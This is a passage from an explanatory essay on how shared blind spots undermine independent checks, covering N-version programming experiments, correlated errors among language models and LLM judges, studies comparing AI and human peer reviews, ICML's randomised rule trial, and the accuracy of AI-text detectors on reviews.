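Here that is 0.3 × 0.1 plus 0.07 cubed, or 3.03%, about thirty times what the ministry would expect from multiplying the three miss rates. Nearly all the missed faults come from the common cause, so a fourth check that relies on the same model would lower the total only to 3.00%. Halving the common share would lower it to about 1.6%.

The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a common cause always defeats every check, when a real one might defeat only two out of three. The 30% figure is also only an illustration. But people who work separately do share blind spots, and the classic demonstration comes from software.

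In the 1980s engineers hoped to make critical programs reliable by having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. This works best if the versions fail on different inputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions fail independently, using 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and was told not to discuss it with the others. After every program had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more.

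Six of the programs never failed, and every one succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. Given their individual failure rates, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight programs failed.

Some of the shared faults came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles themselves, which is untrue at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson attributed such faults to gaps in the students' mathematics, not to the instructions. In their preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared in programs from both universities, so the faults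 arose because parts of the problem were easy to get wrong in the same way, not because classmates had been in contact.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The agents used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of their programs passed the initial screening. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of these shared failures traced back to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

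Voting still helped a good deal. A single program failed on 387 tests on average, while a majority vote among three failed on 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. The ministry's three checks are likewise worth having, since letting 3% of faults through is much better than 10%, though reporting a rate of 0.1% would be a mistake.

An institution will find it hard to learn which of the two figures is closer to the truth. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, which Butler and Finelli wrote for NASA, argues that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for extremely reliable software. Oversight has a similar problem for a different reason. No one has a record of a fault that every check missed, so the ministry can count such faults only if they cause harm later or it planted them itself.

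### Do different models restore independence?

An obvious remedy is for the experts to use different models. It helps less than the number of brands on the market suggests.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Counting only shared errors keeps two models from seeming similar just because both are accurate. The paper compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions from a public leaderboard called Helm. Pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

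Having the same developer explained little of this. On Helm, it raised the rate by about 2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by about 5, so more accurate models were more alike in the mistakes they still made.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure, which they call CAPA. It compares the observed agreement between two models, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with the agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

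$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% by chance: 81% when both are right and 1% when both are wrong. If they actually agree on 91%, they exceed chance by 9 of a possible 18 percentage points, so their similarity score is 0.5. The full version of the measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. On two sets of difficult questions, similarity rose with accuracy, and the difficulty of individual questions accounted for little of the trend.

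Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three competing companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Kohli and *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling data for online shops, measured larger panels with the formula given above.

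| Panel of models | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 of 9 |
| 21 model and prompt configurations (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 of 21 |
| Five small open-weight models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 of 10 |
| Six leading models and five small ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 of 11 |

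Kohli's panel shows the danger of trusting unanimity. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the models had erred independently, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Answers counted as right if they matched the majority view of 100 people. That standard is debatable for some questions, but ambiguity does not explain the result, because even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent models.

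Findings differ on how much a change of developer helps. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 between configurations from the same model family and at 0.34 across families. In Kohli's data the difference was slight, and the most strongly correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found no real difference among leading models, but the leading models' errors correlated at only 0.07 with those of the small open-weight models. More independent panels were not always more accurate. The mixed panel of eleven reached 91.5% accuracy by majority vote, while a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%. Three independent judges as accurate as those three models would have reached about 98%.

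Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why less correlation may buy so little. They studied false agreement, which occurs when two models both accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the rate of false agreement is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

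The first term is the overlap expected from independent models, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 4% of the time. A correlation of 0.36 raises that rate to 9.8%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 only reduces it to 8.2%. Pairing a model with one from another family could lose that gain if the second model were slightly less accurate.

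Gorbett and colleagues measured shared errors among 15 open-weight models from five families, using five sets of true and false claims. They examined the models' written answers and also probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs that it treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Checking for disagreement between two probes caught only about 40% of the mistakes made by the more accurate one. On three of the five sets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted in their written answers were false.

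All these experiments tested models on questions with a fixed right answer, and none included experts who consulted the models. The influence calculation can give a rough estimate of how much a human panel would gain from using different models. Suppose that ten experts each move their judgment halfway towards the answer of a different model, and that the models' errors correlate at 0.56, as they do for GPT, Claude and Grok. The panel is then worth 5.7 unaided experts, compared with 3.6 when everyone uses the same model. At Kohli's correlation of 0.39, it is worth 7.3. Using different models thus recovers about a third of the loss in the first case and somewhat over half in the second. These estimates are probably optimistic, because ten experts are unlikely to each use a different model.

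### When the model is related to the system under review

Experts evaluating an AI system may consult a model related to it. For example, a tester might use a company's public chatbot to check answers from the company's new model. This is a problem even if the tester works alone, because the chatbot is likely to make the same mistakes the tester is supposed to find.

Kim, Garg and colleagues showed the mechanism by having models grade other models. A grader marks a wrong answer correct when it would have given the same answer. Each grader therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, and often overrated models from its own developer most. It also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked down right answers to questions it would have got wrong.

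Suppose the new system answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong, and the assistant is also wrong on 100 of those 200. When two models on Helm are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. At that rate, a tester who trusted the assistant would miss 60 errors and report an error rate of 14% when the true rate is 20%. For two related models from Meta, one built on the other, the rate of shared wrong answers was 97%. With an assistant that similar to the system under review, the tester would miss 97 errors and report an error rate of about 10%.

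Goel and colleagues found that the bias extends beyond a developer's own models. They had nine models grade the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. Grades were higher when the two models were more similar, even after controlling for the graded model's true accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, a large Qwen model from Alibaba marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, though the small Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

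Adding more testers would not solve this if they all used related assistants, because they would overlook the same errors. Testers also can't always tell which models are related. In the most striking case in Kim, Garg and colleagues' data, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described any connection. An institution can look for such overlap by comparing the two models' mistakes, but only if it knows which assistant the tester used.

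## Does model assistance make expert judgments worse?

The calculations above mostly assume that the model is no more accurate than the experts who consult it. If models now judge better than experts, the case for looking for hidden assistance is weaker. A reviewer who secretly gives a manuscript to a good model may send the editor a better review than they would have written alone, and an institution that punishes this could get worse advice.

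### A model against well-paid experts

The best evidence for this objection comes from King and Worthington's (2026) *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They used 124 manuscripts submitted since 2019 to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on academics' drafts before they go to a journal. The experts had written 134 reviews, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated the reviews they received as high or very high quality. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed every manuscript both with only the human reviewers' instructions and with a prompt written for the task and web search.

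The judge was GPT-5.5, a model from a different company. It ranked the two reviews in each pair overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods and sources, and scored each from 0 to 10. It judged every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. GPT-5.5 preferred the model's review in 132 of the 134 pairs and gave inconsistent results for the other two, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). Three former journal editors, who did not know which reviews came from a model, judged ten pairs each and together chose the model's review in 26 of 30 judgments.

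The model kept its advantage when King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in its style or compared only reviews of similar length (Turner, 2026, *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*). This suggests that the judge did not simply prefer fluent or longer text. The advantage also remained when GPT-5.5 could read the full manuscript (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). King and Worthington then checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts and found that 57 of the model's 1,039 claims were wrong (5.5%), compared with 152 of the humans' 956 (15.9%).

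*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects other readers' criticisms that nearly all the manuscripts were quantitative, that a model had written the criteria for comparison, and that the editors may not have known the subjects well. The editors also had not read the manuscripts, so they could tell which review looked more useful but not which was right. Erz still accepts that models review papers very well.

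A bigger limitation here is that rapidPeer's reviewers help authors improve a draft rather than advise an editor on whether to publish it. King and Worthington did not measure whether the papers improved, or what the collective effects would be if models took over reviewing.

### Comparisons that point the other way

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 specialist scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% of those from each paper's top-rated human reviewer. However, a smaller share of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, at 86.2% compared with 92.3%.

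That seems to contradict King and Worthington's finding that the model made fewer errors. They used a newer model and did not limit the comparison to the best human reviewer of each paper. They also counted errors differently, marking a claim as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it. The weakness that scientists in Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study mentioned most often was ignorance of a field's customs, which a manuscript rarely spells out. For example, GPT-5.2 faulted a particle physics paper for not releasing material that CERN research teams normally keep internal. A specialist would dismiss that complaint, but King and Worthington's method would not count it as an error because nothing in the paper contradicts it.

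Reviewers who write better comments do not necessarily make better recommendations. *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, which had accepted half of them. Two editors, who did not know which reviews came from models, rated the models higher on five of seven criteria. However, the models' recommendations matched the journal's decision for 67.5% of manuscripts, compared with 71.9% for the majority view of the human reviewers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison slightly favours the humans, because the journal presumably considered their reviews when it made its decisions.

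Human reviewers of 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. Editors want that variety from a second reviewer. Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok, who ran the comparison in 2026, concluded that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks critical judgment and awareness of context.

These comparisons suggest that a leading model can now give an author more useful comments than many human reviewers. They do not show that it is better at deciding what to publish. They also compare models with people, whereas hidden assistance usually involves a person using a model.

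### ICML's randomised comparison

ICML's two rules on model assistance, a ban and a permissive rule, let researchers test how reviews change with the amount of assistance. Kim, Deng and colleagues took the 16,877 papers whose authors would accept either rule and randomly moved a tenth of them to the ban. The rest stayed under the permissive rule, although some of their reviewers were still bound by the ban.

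| Outcome | Papers moved to the ban | Papers under the permissive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Mean score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Mean reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Mean review length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Only the difference in length is clearly larger than chance would produce. Area chairs rated reviews written under the permissive rule 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, and about half of that gap disappeared after adjusting for length.

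A second comparison covered 940 papers that each had some reviewers randomly assigned to one rule and some to the other. The two groups' scores for the same paper differed by an average of 0.002 points, and the area chairs saw no difference in quality.

The experiment estimates the effect of the rule, not the effect of using a model. Many reviewers used models despite the ban, and by Pangram's count the ban raised the share of human-written reviews by only 13 percentage points. If only 13 in 100 reviewers changed their behaviour, the effect on those 13 could be nearly eight times the difference between the groups. The data allow a difference of up to 0.07 points between the groups, so using a model could have changed a reviewer's score by as much as half a point. The conference's anonymous survey found a gap in model use of 69 percentage points between the two rules, which implies a maximum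 effect of about 0.1 points.

Much of the extra use under the permissive rule was also probably for the polishing and explanation it allowed, which are unlikely to change a score. The experiment provides little evidence about reviewers who let a model decide what was wrong with a paper.

Equal averages also don't show whether reviewers make the same mistakes. Three reviewers who share a blind spot can give the same average score as three who err independently, but, like the ministry's three checks, they will all miss the same flaw far more often.

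Committees with equal acceptance rates can likewise make very different decisions. Kim, Yoon and colleagues note that in 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same tenth of that year's submissions. Both times, one committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

The spread of ICML's scores is better evidence. If a shared model had led reviewers of the same paper to make similar errors, those errors would have cancelled out less, and papers' average scores would probably have varied more. They varied slightly less under the permissive rule, with a standard deviation of 0.72 compared with 0.74 under the ban. This is only weak evidence against correlated errors, because the correlation could have risen while each reviewer's own error fell.

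### How assisted reviews differ

Reviews written with model assistance may differ in what they discuss even when their scores do not. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, analysed 188,198 reviews submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS between 2016 and 2025. They used a classifier to sort sentences by topic, such as clarity or originality, and the word-frequency method of Liang and colleagues to identify reviews that a model had probably helped write. Those reviews devoted more of their text to summarising the paper and surface clarity, and less to originality and replicability.

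The labels are noisy because that method is unreliable for any single review. Reviewers who use models might also have less to say about originality even without them. Wu and colleagues found that the topics assisted reviews covered made the recommendations slightly more informative, so these reviews were still of some use to editors. But if several reviewers of one paper summarise it well and neglect its originality, the editor may accept something that is not new.

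*Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of labels by having five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, review papers that people had also reviewed. The dataset contains nearly 790,000 reviews, half of them human. The generated reviews were less specific, more favourable and more confident than the human ones, even though the prompts told the models what decision to reach based on the human reviews.

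All five models are now old, and favourable verdicts seem to depend heavily on the model and the prompt. In *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers*, a study of 300 ophthalmology manuscripts, human reviewers initially recommended rejection 73% of the time, while ChatGPT and Gemini did so 2%. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a test of six OpenAI models on 137 papers from a conference that had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Four accepted almost everything, while the more recent o3 and GPT-5 accepted nearly two-thirds. In Zancanaro and colleagues' cardiology test, by contrast, the models recommended rejection in 41% of their reviews and major revision in the rest.

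Reviewers who rely on a model that is consistently too kind or too harsh will share its bias, which adds to any loss from correlated errors.

### When better judges make a worse panel

Suppose, in favour of the objection, that a model makes every expert more accurate and introduces no constant error. The panel can still get worse. Ten judges whose errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.1, which is within the range for unaided people in Kohli's data, produce an average with error variance

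$$\frac{1 + 9 \times 0.1}{10} = 0.19$$

Now let a shared model halve each judge's error variance but raise the correlation to 0.8:

$$0.5 \times \frac{1 + 9 \times 0.8}{10} = 0.41$$

Although every judge has improved, the panel's error variance has more than doubled. For the panel to be as accurate as before at a correlation of 0.8, each judge's error variance would have to fall to 0.19/0.82, or about 0.23, which means the model would have to more than halve each judge's typical error.

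The size of the panel changes the answer.

| Judges | Error variance of the average, unaided | Error variance of the average, assisted | Break-even variance for each assisted judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Very many | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.125 |

This kind of assistance would help an editor who averages two reviewers' scores, slightly hurt an editor who averages three, and badly hurt a forecasting organiser with ten members.

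The result also depends on the two correlations. The assisted panel would be better if the ten experts' own errors already correlated at more than about 0.34, perhaps because they all trained in the same school of thought. It would also be better if assistance halved each judge's error variance but left the correlation below about 0.31. None of the studies above measured both accuracy and error correlation among experts who used a model, so we don't yet know where a real panel would fall in this table. King and Worthington found that their model made about a third as many wrong claims as the human reviewers, but the share of wrong claims doesn't measure error variance, and they did not test whether the model's mistakes would recur across reviewers.

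### Running the model openly

An institution can benefit from a model's accuracy and keep its experts' judgments independent by running the model itself and counting its output as one opinion. AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, did something similar. Each of the 22,977 papers it sent for full review received at least two human reviews and one clearly labelled review from a system built on GPT-5. The system used code and web search and produced all its reviews in less than a day, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). In a survey with 5,834 responses, participants preferred the AI reviews to the human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy, though Verma notes that they also thought the system overemphasized minor issues.

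An institution could gain accuracy by adding a model's opinion separately instead of having each expert rely on it. In the example of the ten judges, the assisted panel above could arise if each expert gave two-thirds of the weight to a model with an error variance of 0.875, slightly better than any one of them, and errors unrelated to theirs. The panel's error variance is then 0.41. If the experts instead judge unaided and the organiser adds the same model as an eleventh opinion with equal weight, the error variance is 0.16, which is lower than that of either the assisted panel or the ten experts alone.

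Kim, Yoon and colleagues' comparison of criticisms also supports adding a single model. They paired criticisms of the same paper from different reviewers and counted how often both made the same point about the same part of the paper. This happened in about 3% of pairs from two humans, 5% from a human and a model, and 21% from two different models. A model therefore repeats a human reviewer's criticisms almost as rarely as another human would, but a second model would add less because it repeats the first model's criticisms more often.

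If an institution already has the model's opinion, a hidden copy adds no information, but it is harmless only when such copies are few. In the example, if one of the ten experts secretly submits the model's answer, the average of all eleven opinions is about as accurate as before. If five do, the error variance rises from 0.16 to 0.32, because the model now accounts for six of the eleven opinions. Without the official model review, the variance would be slightly lower, at 0.29. An organiser who could identify and discard the five copies would reduce it to 0.22, so detection is still useful.

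A labelled AI review can also reduce independence if experts see it too early. According to Verma, about one in seven of the AAAI-26 committee members and chairs who responded said the AI review had changed their evaluation. Some of those changes were presumably corrections, but an institution that wants independent opinions should collect the human reviews before showing anyone the AI review.

The argument for a single official review is weaker if experts get better results from a model than the institution does. Skilled use does improve results. On a benchmark built by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, GPT-5.4 found 27% of the human reviewers' best criticisms when limited to five points per paper and 42% when allowed fifteen, with no loss of quality. With Claude Opus 4.7, 71% of criticisms met the standard in one reviewing tool and 58% in another. But an institution can copy a good prompt or buy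 a good tool once and use it for every paper, so skilled prompting alone is a poor reason to let each expert consult a model in private.

Experts with different knowledge can catch different mistakes when they check a model's work. A particle physicist would delete GPT-5.2's complaint about CERN's internal material, and a statistician might delete a different mistake from the same review. Such checking can make the work more accurate and the experts' remaining errors less alike, but it will not catch everything. The physicians who consulted CORA gave up a correct answer in about a third of the cases where the assistant was wrong.

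An expert who openly corrects the official review tells the editor which of its points are wrong and why. If the expert hides the model's part, the editor sees only a review that resembles the official one and cannot tell whether the expert checked the shared points or just left them in.

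## Can writing style show that a model wrote a judgment?

With the best detectors, an editor can now usually tell from a review's text alone that a model wrote most of it, unless the reviewer took steps to disguise this. Detectors are riskier to use when reviewers may have had a model polish their own writing, and no detector can establish whose judgment a review expresses.

### How detectors work

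The simplest detectors measure features of the text. Saha and colleagues built one that uses 38 of them, including average sentence length, the share of words that occur only once, and the percentages of verbs, adjectives and punctuation marks. The program learns from examples which combinations are typical of model-written reviews.

A different method uses a language model to measure how predictable a text is. Models write by assigning a probability to every possible next word and usually picking one of the likelier ones, so their text tends to be more predictable than a person's. If $p(x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the $i$-th word after reading the words before it, a text of $L$ words has the score

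$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(x_i)$$

A score closer to zero points to a model. Here is the calculation for one short sentence, with invented probabilities:

| Word | Probability, given the words before it | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| paper | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| is | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| well | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| written | 0.80 | −0.22 |

The average is −1.10. If the reviewer had written "The paper is oddly silent", the last two words might have had probabilities of 0.001 and 0.02, and the average would have been −2.95. A detector with its threshold at −2 would flag the first sentence and pass the second. Yet a person could have written the first sentence, since reviewers called papers well written long before language models existed. Averaging over a whole review makes false flags less likely, but a person who writes conventional prose can still get a model-like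 score.

The method has another weakness, which is that the detector has the review but not the prompt. A model reviewing a paper on volcanic glass will use mineral names that look improbable out of context, so its review may pass as human. Binoculars, an open-source detector, corrects for this with a second model. It divides the improbability of the actual words by the improbability of the words that the second model would have predicted in the same places, with the first model judging both:

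$$\frac{-\sum_i \log p_1(x_i)}{-\sum_i \sum_v p_2(v)\log p_1(v)}$$

Here $v$ runs over every word that could come at position $i$, and a low ratio suggests that a model wrote the text. An unusual topic raises both the numerator and the denominator. The volcanic glass review might score 3.0/3.6 per word, or 0.83. A person's review of a more ordinary paper might have the same numerator but a denominator of 2.7, which gives 1.11. Fast-DetectGPT, another open-source detector, similarly compares each word with the alternatives that a model might have chosen.

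Commercial detectors mostly learn from examples to distinguish human from model-written text. Pangram's developers train their program on human texts and on model-written texts that closely match them, so that it can't rely on topic to tell them apart. They then look for human texts that the program still misclassifies and train it further on those. Descriptions of GPTZero's detector differ. Saha and colleagues describe a neural network trained on human and model text, whereas Epoch AI, a research group that tested three commercial detectors in 2026, describes a system based on how predictable the words are and how much that predictability varies across the text. The detector may well use both methods, but the company does not publish the details.

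### Open-source detectors at low false positive rates

Yu and colleagues tested 18 open-source detectors on their large collection of human-written and model-written reviews, and Binoculars did best overall. They set each detector's threshold to flag only 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of human reviews written before ChatGPT's release, then counted how many model-written reviews it caught in a separate set.

| Model that wrote the review | Caught at a 0.1% target | Caught at a 0.5% target | Caught at a 1% target |
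|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.1% | 33.6% | 45.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.5% | 65.8% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61.5% | 78.0% | 85.5% |

Each of the other 17 caught less than 20% of each model's reviews at the 1% target. The thresholds also flagged a different share of human reviews than intended when applied to new reviews. Binoculars was set to flag 0.1% of human reviews but flagged 0.2%, which doubles the number of wrongful accusations.

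Detectors often look much better than this in summary statistics. Given one review by GPT-4o and one by a human, Binoculars scores GPT-4o's as more model-like about 96% of the time. Yet it catches only 17% of GPT-4o's reviews at the strictest setting. This is because the 96% counts every pair equally, while the strictest setting depends on the few human reviews that look most like a model's.

Yu and colleagues generated 6,000 reviews with instructions to avoid the habits of AI reviewers, such as generic criticism and a lack of references to earlier work. The detectors still separated these from human reviews about as well as before. One detector, Binoculars, did even better on reviews from three systems that assign reviewer personas or work in several steps.

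Edited reviews were harder to classify. When GPT-4o made minimal edits to human reviews, Binoculars at its strictest setting flagged 0.6% of them, several times its rate for unedited reviews. It flagged 2.5% after extensive editing and 9.2% after the heaviest editing. An institution that banned editing and relied on this setting would therefore miss over 90% of violations.

### Commercial detectors and polished reviews

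Commercial detectors do far better on fully generated text. Saha and colleagues ran Pangram, GPTZero and three open-source detectors on a collection that grew to 50,156 reviews across the five levels of assistance described earlier, including some they had disguised with a paraphrasing tool. The table gives results for the harder part of the collection, which uses five newer models and at least four prompts per level. For the two commercial detectors, only the verdict "AI" counts as a detection, and "Mixed" counts as a pass.

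| Kind of review | Pangram | GPTZero | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, basic prompt | 97.0% | 96.0% | 72.1% | 21.6% |
| Generated, elaborate prompt | 99.3% | 95.8% | 68.2% | 22.3% |
| Model text from human points | 92.6% | 89.4% | 63.1% | 14.1% |
| Polished | 3.1% | 3.4% | 4.6% | 0.1% |
| Fully human | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Across both kinds of fully generated review combined, Pangram caught 98.3% and GPTZero caught 95.8%. Pangram's false positive rate of zero on human reviews may be slightly too low, because these old reviews are public and the company could have trained on them.

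The open-source detectors rank differently in the two studies. Fast-DetectGPT caught all the reviews fully generated by GPT-4o and a Llama model in the easier part of Saha and colleagues' collection, but fewer than 1% of GPT-4o's reviews in Yu and colleagues' test at the 1% target. The difference probably comes from the setup, such as which language models do the scoring, so an institution cannot pick an open-source detector from a published ranking and expect the same performance.

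The 3% rate for polished reviews averages quite different cases. Pangram classed 0.5% of reviews polished by GPT-5 as AI, but 5.5% of those polished by a Qwen model. GPTZero's rates ranged from 1.3% to 9.2%. For these reviews, the prompt told the model to preserve the content, and the researchers discarded any that grew by more than a quarter. With looser prompts, Pangram classed about a fifth of polished reviews as AI.

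Saha and colleagues also tested other kinds of permitted help. When they accepted every suggestion from the grammar checker Grammarly on 100 human reviews, Pangram classed 89 of the results as human, 11 as mixed and none as AI. When they asked models to polish reviews in a personal style, with British spelling, short sentences and no semicolons or dashes, Pangram still classed 2.4% as AI.

Under a total ban on model use, the problem is that detectors miss violations. Pangram classified 74.7% of model-polished reviews as human, so it would miss most reviewers who broke the ban only to improve their English. GPTZero classified 10.5% of them as human, but it also flagged 1% of the reviews that people wrote unaided.

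Pangram flagged many more reviews under ICML's ban than the survey's admissions would suggest. Grammar checkers, which the ban allowed, probably explain little of this gap, because even the heaviest use of Grammarly put only about 11% of human reviews in the mixed category. More reviewers therefore probably broke the ban than admitted it. The Grammarly test was small, though, and other tools may change more of the text.

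### Disguise, and unfamiliar models

A reviewer can run a generated review through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detection. When Saha and colleagues rewrote generated reviews with one called Undetectable AI, the three open-source detectors caught none of them. GPTZero still classed 86.7% as AI. Pangram classed 44.6% as AI and another 48.2% as mixed, so it remained useful for enforcing a total ban on AI but not a rule that allows mixed reviews.

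The tool was worst for reviewers who had broken no rule but were nervous about being flagged. When the tool rewrote reviews that people had written and a model had only polished, GPTZero classified 65.6% of them as AI, up from 3.0% before the rewrite. Pangram's rate rose only from 3.0% to 3.6%.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found Pangram robust to humanizers, including StealthGPT. Their finding may differ from that of Saha and colleagues because the two studies used different tools, or because Saha and colleagues count a mixed verdict as a miss.

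Because reviews resemble one another, a conference might get better results by training its own detector on them. The best classifier that Saha and colleagues trained caught at least 99.9% of the reviews generated by familiar models, including those written from human points, and wrongly flagged 1.4% of polished reviews. They then left one model out of the training data at a time and tested the classifier on that model's reviews.

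The results varied unpredictably with which model was left out of training. With Llama 3.1 left out, the same classifier caught only 86% to 92% of the generated reviews, and the detector based on 38 features caught 39% to 52%. With Qwen left out, the better classifier still caught every generated review but wrongly flagged 11.5% of polished ones. With GPT-5 left out, it did well at both tasks. A classifier learns the patterns of the models in its training data, and a new model may lack those patterns or leave stronger traces when it polishes a review. Shen and Wang's detector, trained on one model's reviews, may share this weakness.

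Fast-DetectGPT, a probability-based detector, caught slightly more of the generated reviews when it was given the paper under review, but its false positive rate on polished reviews rose from 4.6% to 9.5%. Having the paper presumably makes human reviews easier to predict too, because they also discuss it.

### Small error rates in large pools

At a conference with 75,000 reviews, a false positive rate of 0.1% could mean up to 75 wrongful accusations. But if reviewers had polished half of those reviews within the rules and written the other half unaided, Pangram's 3.1% rate would wrongly put about 1,160 reviews under suspicion.

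Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution set the highest false positive rate it will tolerate, then compare how much AI text each detector catches within that cap. They tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an open-source detector on many kinds of text. Only Pangram met a cap of 0.5% while still detecting AI text accurately. They call that cap stringent, but among 75,000 human-written reviews it would still allow 375 false accusations.

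Independent tests have found few or no false positives for Pangram. Epoch AI collected 495 passages from blogs, fiction and scientific writing published before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, while Originality.ai flagged 19, 16 of them fiction. *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It* reports that Pangram classed as human all 278 student responses written before ChatGPT's release. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that neither Pangram nor Grammarly's detector made a mistake on ten old articles, while Sidekicker classed every one as mostly AI-generated.

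These tests are too small to establish an error rate as low as 0.1%. Zero errors in 495 passages is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, or 450 reviews in a pool of 75,000. Zero errors in ten passages is consistent with a rate as high as about 25%. The tests do show that AI detectors shouldn't be praised or dismissed as a group, because some of them would wrongly flag almost everybody.

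According to Chicago Booth's summary of Jabarian and Imas's audit, all three commercial detectors lost accuracy on texts under 50 words, though Pangram's performance largely held up. A forecaster's explanation of a probability can easily be that short.

### How NeurIPS screened position papers

NeurIPS used Pangram in 2026 to screen submitted papers, and its experience shows how much the number of flagged papers depends on the detector's settings. Its position paper track, for papers that argue a point of view, allowed authors to use AI only for copy-editing and similarly peripheral changes. The track chairs described how they enforced this rule (NeurIPS, 2026).

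Pangram divides a paper into windows, usually 250 to 350 words long, and flags a window if it estimates a probability above 0.75 that the window contains AI-generated text. The paper's score is the share of its windows that Pangram flags. Of 969 submissions, 273 scored 100%.

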